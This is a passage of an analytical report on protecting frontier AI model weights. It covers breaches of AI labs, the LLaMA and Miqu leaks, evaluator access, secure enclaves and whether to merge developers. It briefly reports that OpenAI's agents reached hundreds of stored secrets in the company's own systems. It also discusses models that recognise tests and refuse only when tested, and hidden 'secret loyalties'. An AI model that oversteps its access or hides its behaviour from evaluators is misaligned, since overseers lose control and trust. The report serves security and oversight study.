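OpenAI had a similar experience in July. Three researchers from Hacktron, another security start-up, began with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on software from an outside supplier. They uploaded a crafted image that let them run their own code on the forum's server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, a flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them impersonate an employee. The employee had linked a coding assistant to the company's private code, so the researchers could reach that code too.

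To prove it, they submitted a proposed change to the code, then stopped and reported the flaws. They say they didn't study or download the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500. No one reported that they reached weights, but they didn't look for them. Access to a developer's code can put weights at risk because that code includes the programs that load and run models. This is why Anthropic's 2024 plans paired two-person approval with mandatory review of changes to important code.

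The researchers used the same image flaw against other companies during a two-month project that cost less than $3,000 in AI use. They say in TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* that, as far as they know, only Shopify detected them, although they sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' software. A cap that gives defenders 18 days does little for a company that would not notice an intruder for two months.

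International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which are usually passwords and digital keys. No theft of weights came to light, but the number of secrets is a poor guide to how close the agents came, because that depends on what the secrets unlock. A company that gives AI agents access to its systems has to guard the weights against them as well as against human insiders.

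In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a television in a meeting room used by executives. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* describes the suspect as a Saudi citizen, but that alone does not show that a government was involved. If the accusation is true, the recorder could have captured plans and technical ideas, but not model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at some of Anthropic's suppliers used its models without permission earlier in the year, also without taking weights.

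Infobae concludes that each AI laboratory is really two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that pays wages and books meetings with the same software as any ordinary business. In its view, Cathedral, Hacktron and the recorder all got into the ordinary company but failed to get past the protections around the models. They do seem to have got into the ordinary company, but the evidence doesn't show that those protections stopped them. Cathedral and Hacktron were following the rules of programmes that pay people to report flaws, and the recorder was a hidden microphone, which can't copy a computer file. None of these cases was a determined attempt to steal the weights, so none tested how well the weights are protected.

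They do show that a small team can now reach the offices around it with few resources. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said of Cathedral that if a new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind.

### The distance to SL4 and SL5

RAND's proposals for reaching SL5 would change how a company works. They include completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on outside connections, and special hardware that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers. Much of that hardware would take years to develop.

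Anthropic's attempts to explore such measures give some idea of the difficulty. In February 2026 it listed several possible projects, including a continuous vetting programme for people in sensitive jobs and a system in which even researchers could use models only through an interface, without handling the weights directly. By April it had chosen two others, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026): a small imitation of a highly secure research environment and a way to prove that a given answer came from a particular set of weights.

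In May Anthropic postponed the first stage of the secure environment from May 15 to September 30, so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October its position had changed somewhat. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure how much they slowed people down, and begun introducing some of the controls in its real systems. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not concentrated on the physical security these would need.

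The project on proving where answers come from also produced a working prototype. It would help Anthropic discover that an attacker had altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large, first-rate research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it recommends SL4 protection for models that can. Its broadest security programme aims to complete a strong majority of its listed improvements by July 1, 2027, but SL4 is not the target. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive. If the models come early or the work runs late, it could have weights that need SL4 protection before it can provide it.

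It is hard to say whether the other four companies are ahead of Anthropic or behind it. Anthropic's delays are visible because it publishes its goals and records when it moves them, but outsiders cannot see delays at a company that sets no public deadlines. The differences in the table are therefore better evidence of what each company is willing to promise than of how hard its weights are to steal.

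The developers also differ in how much of their infrastructure they control. Google runs its models largely in its own data centres, so it can change the buildings, machines and software itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on cloud companies, and a developer that rents its machines can't reach SL4 unless its cloud providers do too. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, and in October it added their physical security to its goals. Moving a model there could leave one fewer outside company with a copy, but Anthropic will then have to provide the guards, locks and hardware checks that its cloud providers used to supply.

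## What has happened when outsiders were given copies or access

In 2023 and 2024, the weights of two language models became public after their developers gave copies to selected outsiders. Other outsiders, including a nuclear weapons laboratory and several cloud companies, have held copies of closed models, and no leak from them is publicly known. They kept the weights on guarded machines, while the recipients of the two models that became public could apparently store them anywhere. Many more outsiders have used closed models without holding a copy. Some of them also caused trouble, but the developer could stop it.

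### Two leaks through approved recipients

Meta released a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 but restricted access to its weights. It approved researchers case by case, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that government officials and members of civil society could also qualify. It is unclear how many people received a copy. In March, somebody posted a link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the model spread quickly through BitTorrent.

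Approval seems to have been almost the only barrier to getting Meta's model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a letter in which two US senators complained that Meta had not restricted access to the underlying model. Once a recipient had a full copy, its security depended on that person's computer and good faith. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. It may have been an accident on Meta's part, but whoever posted the link presumably did so on purpose. Better training might prevent an accident, but it won't stop a recipient who thinks everyone should have the model.

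A Mistral model also leaked in early 2024, appearing on 4chan under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had trained the model so the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers, and that short list of recipients did not prevent the leak.

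Mensch played down the damage by calling the leaked model old. Mistral had built it on Llama 2, which Meta had already published. But The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that early testers found it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The leaked file was also quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to make it smaller, so RAND's warning that a compressed copy may be almost as useful as the original seems to apply.

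Both leaked files reportedly carried marks that could help identify the source. Mensch said that Mistral's copy had a watermark. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA copy contained a code unique to one recipient and that Meta used such codes to track down leakers. So developers can mark the copies they share. But the marks did not deter either leaker, and they could not reverse the leaks; anyone could still download LLaMA days after it leaked.

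### The copy at Los Alamos

OpenAI took much more care with a copy it delivered in May 2025. Its representatives, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights went onto Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. Because they were delivered by hand, a thief could not intercept them on a network, and OpenAI knew which machine they were going to.

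By August, Venado had moved to a classified network so that scientists could use o3 for nuclear weapons research, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories share the machine, as OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described in January. Their scientists send questions to the model from their desks, much as people use ChatGPT, so only Los Alamos needs to hold the weights.

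Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several research projects. This is one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one of them for less secret work. If the laboratory wants closed models on those machines too, developers will have to decide whether to deliver more copies.

On an isolated network, the people who maintain the machine may still be able to reach the file even if the scientists cannot. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that isolated networks can still be attacked and that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in. Attackers who find a laboratory too difficult can try a company or university that works with it. The argument is mostly about scientific data that these organisations plan to share, so it applies less directly to a file that stays on one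 machine.

CSIS also suggests that a nuclear laboratory might be safer than an ordinary company in one respect. A spy who broke in to steal a commercial model could appear to be preparing an attack on nuclear systems. The US government might then retaliate more severely than it would for industrial espionage, and that prospect might deter some attackers.

Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that classified systems are secure. *Too hot to handle* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze News, reported that Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's Claude Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying the model had found weaknesses in secure government systems during a test. Neither account mentioned Venado,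 and an attacker who finds a weakness may still be unable to copy a two-terabyte file. Still, a developer should not assume that a classified network will stop every attacker.

Nobody has reported a leak from Los Alamos in the 17 months since the delivery. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one copy for a short time. A copy with a 30 percent chance of leaking each year would still have a 60 percent chance of going 17 months without a leak. The copy has probably also become less valuable to a thief, because open models would have caught up with o3 overall by early 2026 at the lags Epoch AI estimated.

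### Cloud companies that serve closed models

Cloud companies have held weights for longer, and Microsoft already had some of OpenAI's in 2023. No leak of closed weights from Microsoft or AWS has become public. But outsiders don't know how many copies these companies hold, so they can't calculate a leak rate.

A cloud company that developers pay to run their models has good reason to be careful, because a leak could lose it that business and frighten its other customers. It also has a large security staff and keeps the weights on its own servers. A researcher who downloaded LLaMA had none of these protections and much less to lose.

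CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, as an example of attackers targeting cloud services. The group used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets. An attacker may therefore be able to use a customer's keys instead of breaking through the cloud company's own defences, though the example doesn't show that Silk Typhoon could have reached the accounts in which a cloud company stores model weights.

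The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files. A spy agency would have no reason to do that, so the cloud companies' record is stronger evidence against public leaks by their employees than against theft by intelligence agencies.

### Whether outsiders are less careful

The weights of LLaMA and Miqu both became public after their developers had shared them with outsiders. These are probably the two leaks that RAND had in mind in 2024. They fit the claim that a developer's partners are less careful than the developer, but two cases are limited evidence, and how much they show depends on how many other shared copies did not leak.

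Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people for access and only one of them posted the model. If Meta had instead let 1,000 equally trustworthy employees take the weights home, it could have expected the same result. The leak would then have more to do with how many people could copy the file than with whether they worked for Meta.

The developers also chose how much protection each model received. Meta wanted many researchers to study LLaMA, and Mistral wanted to start working with customers quickly. OpenAI was delivering a model to a nuclear weapons laboratory that already had guards and isolated computers. So we can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from the recipients and how much from the conditions under which they received the weights. A fair test, which no developer is likely to run, would give similar recipients the same model under different controls, or compare outsiders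 with the developer's own staff under the same controls.

The cases show that outsiders differ greatly. A cloud company that serves a model from guarded servers is unlike a customer whose employees can copy the model to a laptop. The cases also show that a developer that gives access to only a few approved people can still lose the weights if one of them can take away a complete copy.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

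Giving outsiders access without a copy of the weights leads to a different kind of incident. In April 2026 Anthropic let a small group of companies, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, use Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company had detected no breach beyond the contractor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. There is no report that the weights left Anthropic's control, so on the public evidence this was unauthorised use and not a breach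 of the weights.

CBS News describes Anthropic's contractors as companies that help it develop its models, and nothing suggests that the unauthorised users got in through one of the companies Glasswing was meant to help. If they didn't, a shorter list of Glasswing partners would have made no difference. A count of the organisations through which a model might be misused should therefore include contractors as well as customers.

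Anthropic could close accounts and cut off the contractor, whereas Meta could not revoke access to LLaMA after it leaked. But if an unauthorised user had already learned of an exploitable flaw in a widely used program, the danger would last until someone fixed it and people installed the fix.

### From 50 organisations to 120

The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations with access to Mythos from about 50 to about 120. The new organisations would have used the model without receiving copies of its weights, so the main danger was that they would misuse it or let somebody else get access to it.

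A longer list of organisations makes it more likely that one of them will let in an unauthorised user. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year would be about 40 percent with 50 organisations and 70 percent with 120. These figures are invented, and some organisations would be far more careful than others. Even so, a developer that gives access to more than a hundred organisations should probably expect an incident eventually and prepare to detect it quickly.

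Leaving organisations off the list also prevents them from using the model to find their own security flaws. Open models catch up within months, so these organisations may face attackers with a similar model before they have had a chance to prepare. The tests of government systems suggest that even well-protected organisations have undiscovered flaws.

Blaze News reported that in June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and that Anthropic temporarily disabled the model in response. This was much less targeted than removing one careless user, and it presumably interrupted defensive work. Anthropic could do it only because the users didn't have the weights. A government could order a hundred holders of the weights to stop running a model, but it would have to trust or check that each had deleted its copy.

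The government later cleared more than 100 organisations to use the model. That was close to the number the White House had first opposed, so officials evidently did not see 50 as a permanent limit. For remote users, checking each organisation and being able to revoke its access may be more useful than capping how many are allowed.

### What outside evaluators need

Whether to give outside evaluators access is a harder choice, because keeping them out can also make a model less safe. A developer under pressure to release may overlook a dangerous ability or test for it badly. Organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, can check the developer's claims and try methods its staff have not considered.

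How much access an evaluator needs depends on the test. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access reveals part of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or allows fine-tuning. In the fullest form of white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, the activity inside the model and the data used to train it. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that black-box tests can mistake the cause of a model's behaviour. For instance, a model might refuse dangerous requests because it has learned to recognise tests, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

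European rules leave the amount of access uncertain. A code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that people disagree about how much is sufficient. Developers worry about losing secrets, while evaluators complain that they can't see enough to do their work.

Hurel and colleagues tried to make this argument more precise for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants came from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google funded the project. Their access-risk matrix rates eight kinds of access by how much each contributes to theft, tampering and other dangers. The ratings for four of them show why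 the word "access" is too broad.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reaching the machines that run it | Medium | Medium | High | High |

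A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings come from published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They warn that some of the threats are still hypothetical, and many of their real examples did not involve evaluators.

Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from query access as medium because they count distillation as theft. If theft means copying the original weights, an evaluator who can only send queries poses little risk. A developer worried about a breach can therefore allow queries fairly freely and should focus on evaluators who can read the weights or reach the machines. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or insert hidden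 behaviour that affects every later user.

Many of their recommended controls are ordinary security measures, such as making logins expire automatically and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the need for them with a 2025 attack on Salesloft, whose chatbot connected to other companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers stole the chatbot's digital keys and used them to take large amounts of customer data. An honest evaluator with poorly protected keys could expose a developer in the same way.

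Good security is especially hard for small evaluators. The security team that RAND recommends for SL3 could be larger than some evaluation organisations' entire staff. If every evaluator needed its own copy of the weights, only governments and a few large organisations could hold one safely. It would be better to let evaluators test the weights without having to secure them.

### How a secure enclave separates testing from holding

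Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, which stop a machine's operator from reading the data inside, as a protection against model theft. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program. Both inspect its code, including the part that limits what results may leave.
2. The machine loads the program into the enclave, which encrypts its working memory. The operator can switch the machine off but should not be able to look inside.
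3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they match the agreed program, it sends the enclave a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights. The evaluator makes the same check and sends its test questions in encrypted form.
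5. The program runs the tests. If both sides have agreed, it can also examine the activity inside the model. It releases only the permitted results, such as a score for each group of questions.
6. The program ends, and the enclave erases the weights, the questions and the keys.

The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights and keeps the questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. The program can also inspect the model's internals without revealing them, which gives the evaluator many of the benefits of white-box access.

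Even if the enclave ran on the evaluator's own machine, the evaluator would have only an encrypted copy of the weights that it could not use elsewhere, so it would not be a holder unless the enclave failed. The developer could reduce the consequences of a failure by keeping the enclave in its own data centre, where the weights already are. The evaluator would then depend on the enclave to keep its questions secret from the developer.

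Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who stole its signing keys or found a flaw in the chip's design might fake the attestation and trick the developer into unlocking the weights for the wrong program. Someone with physical access to the machine may also learn secrets from its timing, power use or the traffic between its chips. This is a serious problem for a frontier model, which has to run on many chips at once. Jain and colleagues pointed out that weights can remain unencrypted in the graphics chips' memory even when the system uses an enclave.

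The agreed program could also leak the weights if the developer missed a mistake or a trick in it. Limiting the size of the results helps a great deal. If each test could release only ten kilobytes, leaking a two-terabyte model would take 200 million tests. But researchers who want detailed records of the model's internal activity need far more than that, so the developer has to choose between a tighter limit and more informative research.

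The evaluator needs to know that it is testing the same model the public uses. A developer could load a safer version into the enclave and sell a different one. The enclave can confirm which file it ran, but someone still has to show that the public service uses the same file. Anthropic's prototype for proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights might eventually help.

Enclaves work well for tests that both sides can describe in advance. They are less convenient for an evaluator who wants to follow up on something strange, because each new program needs approval. A developer could approve a flexible set of tools instead of individual tests, but the more the tools can do, the harder it is to rule out that they could be used to extract the weights.

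### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can also work inside a developer's company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. If the evaluators use the developer's own machines, the number of organisations holding the weights stays the same.

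Embedded evaluators add to the number of insiders. If 300 employees can already reach the weights, giving six evaluators the same permission raises the number by 2 percent. Sending a copy to the evaluators' own office would also add another set of machines and administrators. The developer can lower the risk further by having the evaluators run tests through a restricted interface that would prevent them from copying the weights.

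An evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff may learn valuable techniques from meetings and conversations, and an enclave does not prevent this. The developer can require embedded evaluators to keep those techniques confidential, but an overly broad agreement could also stop them from warning the public about a danger.

It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent, because the developer controls the building and the computers. It may be able to watch what they test, or end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. Evaluators who rely on the developer for future work may also hesitate to criticise it. Publishing the terms of access and letting evaluators report their findings without the developer's approval would help outsiders judge how free the evaluators are.

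With the right permission, an evaluator embedded in the company could check things that testing the model can't reveal. They could look for stray copies of the weights, count the people who can open the weights, and check whether colleagues read the requests they approve. For this work, the developer would have to embed security specialists as well as people who test models.

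## Whether cutting the number of holders further would help

If every holder is another place the weights could leak from, a single holder may seem safest. A developer can refuse to share copies of its own model, but only a government could plausibly merge the developers or stop all but one of them from training frontier models.

The idea has some support in Washington. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She suggests the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that no private company could train a frontier model, though people dispute whether the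 law would allow this. She takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea. But she lists theft of the weights among the emergencies the project should plan for, so she doesn't assume centralising would prevent it.

### What merging the developers would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several. They call it a rough research note and stress their uncertainty. By "western" they mostly mean American. Their analysis is about the number of frontier developers, and only indirectly about the number of copies of one model.

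They give two reasons why a single project would be harder to steal from. First, it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. Second, it would have more to spend on security than any company it replaced, and would probably work closely enough with the US government to use its best protection. The second reason extends the earlier argument about who can afford good security.

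Hadshar and Davidson explain how this advantage could shrink or disappear. A foreign government that saw the United States put everything into one project might try harder to steal its weights, and might try sooner, leaving the project less time to build its defences. Separate companies could also become safer without merging if the government secured them or required them to secure themselves, or if research made strong protection cheaper.

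A single project could also be bigger than all the companies it replaced combined. Hadshar and Davidson point out that some weaknesses, such as the number of security systems, grow with the number of projects, while others grow with the total number of people and buildings. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar gave the example of three companies with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then hired heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 staff instead of 300.

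Total staff is a crude measure of this danger, because most employees don't need access to the weights. But a project in a hurry may find it hard to keep the number of people with access low.

Merging developers may not reduce the number of organisations that hold weights by much. If the merged project ran its models in the data centres of three cloud companies, four organisations would still have copies. The government could move the models to its own data centres, but it would first have to build enough of them.

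Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is unclear whether centralising development in one project would make theft less likely, because the weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger. They think centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is more skilled than most and would have the most reason to increase its efforts. A merger might therefore keep a model away from criminals while doing little to protect America's lead.

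### Whether several projects are only as secure as the weakest

Some readers thought this conclusion was too favorable to having several projects. One commenter on LessWrong did not believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because the least secure project would determine how safe they all were. The commenter added that if more projects had a given ability, more people could talk carelessly or spy.

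Hadshar agreed that one project would probably be more secure, though she was less sure than her critic. She thought the main question was whether several projects could be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at SL4, and maybe SL5. She also doubted that one project would employ fewer people, since its purpose would probably be to outpace China.

Nobody tested her estimate in that exchange. SL4 is a demanding standard, and Anthropic's difficulties with isolated networks in 2026 suggest that bringing even one company up to it could take years. Securing five projects would take longer than securing one if the obstacle is a shortage of government specialists. It might not take much longer if the obstacle is hardware that nobody has developed yet, because all five could use the hardware once it existed.

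Another commenter illustrated the weakest-link objection with made-up numbers. Suppose that hacking a single project succeeds half the time, while attackers who must divide their efforts among three companies succeed against each one a third of the time. The chance that they get at least one model is 70 percent. For three companies to be as safe as the single project, each would have to cut its own risk below 21 percent.

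The commenter based this on variation between companies. A government project would probably take security at least as seriously as the average company, but some companies would be below average, and thieves could target those. The calculation assumes that all three companies have models of similar ability, which the commenter admitted was a bad assumption. A thief who cares only about the best model would gain less from breaking into the third-place company than into the leader.

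Another disagreement was over whether to compare a single project with separate companies at the same date or at the same level of capability. Next year, a single project with everybody's computing power might have a better model than any separate company would, which would make it a more attractive target. But it may be fairer to compare them when their models are equally capable. One critic argued that the motive for theft would then be the same, so the better-protected single project would be safer. The authors replied that China would infer from the decision to centralise how much the United States valued AGI, and would therefore put more effort into theft at any level of capability.

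An early attack would also yield a weaker model, and one commenter thought that such a model might do little harm. Hadshar agreed but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

### How much risk one project can afford

The four careful holders in the earlier example each had an independent 2 percent chance of a breach per year (an invented figure), which gave a 7.8 percent chance of at least one breach among them. Merging them into a single project would lower the risk only if that project's own yearly risk, given the attacks it attracts, stayed below 7.8 percent.

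The project could be almost four times as likely to suffer a breach as any one of the old holders without raising the overall risk, but that margin would be used up if attackers all switched to the project. Suppose each old holder faced one serious attack a year, and all four attacks now fall on the project. If its defences are no better than theirs were, its chance of surviving all four is 0.98 to the fourth power, the same as before. The merger lowers the risk only if the project has better defences or some of the attackers give up.

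The better the single project's defences, the more attacks it could face and still be about as safe as the four holders together. It could face eight attacks a year if each had a 1 percent chance of success, or sixteen if each had a 0.5 percent chance.

Merging the holders into a single project reduces the chance of a breach only if that project's yearly risk stays below a certain limit. The limit, shown in the table, depends on how secure the old holders were and how attackers chose between them.

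| Holders replaced | If their breaches were independent | If one attack a year hit the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 2% | 4.0% | 2% |
| Four at 2% | 7.8% | 2% |
| Three at 2% and one at 15% | 20.0% | 15% |
| Four at 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Merging looks best when one of the old holders is careless, but removing only that holder would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5.9 percent and leave three separate organisations. In the last row, a government brings all four holders up to a high standard, as Hadshar hopes. Merging would then lower the risk only if the single project kept its own risk below 2 percent while being the most attractive target in the world.

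The weakest-link model supports merging less than the critics who use it suggest. If four equally careful holders face one attack a year between them, merging them removes no attacks, so the new project lowers the risk of a breach only if it is better defended than each of the old holders was. The weakest-link objection is an argument for merging only if some projects would be much less secure than others.

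Early attacks could cancel the benefit of having fewer holders. Four holders that each face a 2 percent annual risk of a breach have a 33 percent chance of at least one breach over five years. Suppose a single new project needed two years to complete its defences, after which its risk fell to 1 percent a year. Its five-year risk would be lower than that of the four holders only if its risk in each of the first two years was below about 17 percent. A spy agency that knew the defences were coming would have a good reason to attack before they were complete.

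These calculations treat every breach as equally bad, which also favours merging. If each of four developers has a $100 million model and a 2 percent risk, their combined average loss, measured by training cost as before, is $8 million a year. A merged project that spent the whole $400 million on one model would need a risk below 2 percent to lose less than that on average. A single project that is ahead of everyone would also have more to lose in one theft.

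### Why Forethought leans against one project

The effect on theft was unclear, so Hadshar and Davidson based their view on how centralising would concentrate power. Their best guess was that centralising would be harmful on balance, though they were very uncertain.

They expected a single project to have more resources than any competing company and fewer limits on how it used them. It would not have to sell its best models to keep up with rivals, so it could keep them for itself while everyone else used weaker ones. It would be closer to the government than several companies could be, since one president and a limited number of officials can pay more attention to one project than to five. In the worst case, they thought, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

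When there are several developers, each has rivals with the expertise to recognise bad security practice and a commercial reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson worried that secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases that make a model serve a small group, would be easier to install unnoticed if no rival experts existed. Poor protection of the weights might also go unnoticed for longer. A government that inspects its own project has less reason to publish embarrassing findings than one that inspects a private company.

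A well-designed single project could limit these dangers. It might train and test models but let private companies adapt them and sell access. Congress could restrict the project's right to lobby or to invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson thought such rules would be less reliable than competition, because officials could later reverse them, while a company that ignores its competitors goes out of business.

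Some of the remedies would increase the number of holders. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. ("Effective" computing accounts for improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations.) Each buyer would become a holder, although of a weaker model. Hadshar and Davidson also suggested requiring the leader to sell cheap remote access, which would limit its power without adding any holders.

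They also thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the choice between them. In a later comment, a co-author, apparently Davidson, wrote that two projects were probably better than one but also better than six. This was a guess based partly on racing between companies, so it doesn't show how many projects would make theft least likely.

### Uranium in one building

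No country has merged its frontier AI developers, so the nearest evidence comes from governments' efforts to keep other dangerous things in a few places. The United States has spent years moving weapons-grade nuclear material to fewer sites. Sandia National Laboratories gave up its last large quantities in 2008, and Lawrence Livermore in 2012. At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, the government built a fortified store, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, to hold uranium from older buildings.

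Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences, reached the uranium storage building and defaced it. The Department of Energy Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what the guards did. One silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the trespassers on camera but didn't notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

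A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the faults on security. One company maintained the equipment and another employed the guards. The government's favourable reviews relied on the site contractors' reports on themselves. The inspector general thought unjustified confidence in Y-12's defences may have made people complacent.

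In December 2011 the agency in charge of Y-12 told the site to plan for lower security spending. Headquarters officials said the main reasons were changes to the site's footprint and better technology. The guard company stopped nightly patrols inside the buildings and planned to cut 70 jobs, but dropped the job cuts after the break-in. Having less to guard can thus become an argument for spending less on security. The case for merging AI developers assumes that the money saved by closing several security systems goes into the one that remains.

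Inspection had problems too. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that an inspector preparing to test the guards after the break-in found the next day's test in a guard-force official's patrol vehicle. Officials had to rewrite the test. In 2004, the same office had found that two guards saw computer simulations of test scenarios in advance, and it had heard of similar behaviour going back to the mid-1980s. Fewer sites are easier to inspect, but their staff may also learn how to pass after years of repeated visits.

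The failure at Y-12 shows that a government can concentrate something dangerous, pay heavily to protect it and still fail to repair a camera. But it is a single case, and nobody took any uranium. It doesn't show that the material would have been safer in ten places, some of which might have had worse guards and less money.

Unlike model weights, uranium is heavy, and a theft leaves less of it behind, so an inventory can reveal the loss. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. Concentrating uranium also has a drawback, because a thief who gets into the only store could take more than a thief who gets into one of ten. Deleting spare copies of one model doesn't have this drawback, but merging developers with different models could, because a thief could then take several models in one break-in.

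### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways. A larger force is more likely to include someone who helps the attackers and can disable the rest of the defence, an example of what engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to respond, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

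Sagan's argument is about the number of guards rather than the number of sites, but it challenges one of the main claims for a single project, that a bigger organisation can get better protection by hiring more people. The strength of the challenge depends on how much each new guard weakens the others. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing the assumptions in one of Sagan's models, in which a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points.

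If p is each guard's chance of success when there are n guards, and one success is enough, the whole force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Sagan's assumption and to three alternatives Bunn proposed. In the last alternative, a single guard at a large site is nearly useless, and each added guard makes all the guards more effective until the force reaches ten.

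| Effect of each added guard on every guard's chance | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 points, from 75% | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiplied by 0.85, from 75% | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiplied by 0.95, from 75% | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Multiplied by 1.2, from 10% | 10% | 23% | 37% | 53% | 69% | 82% |

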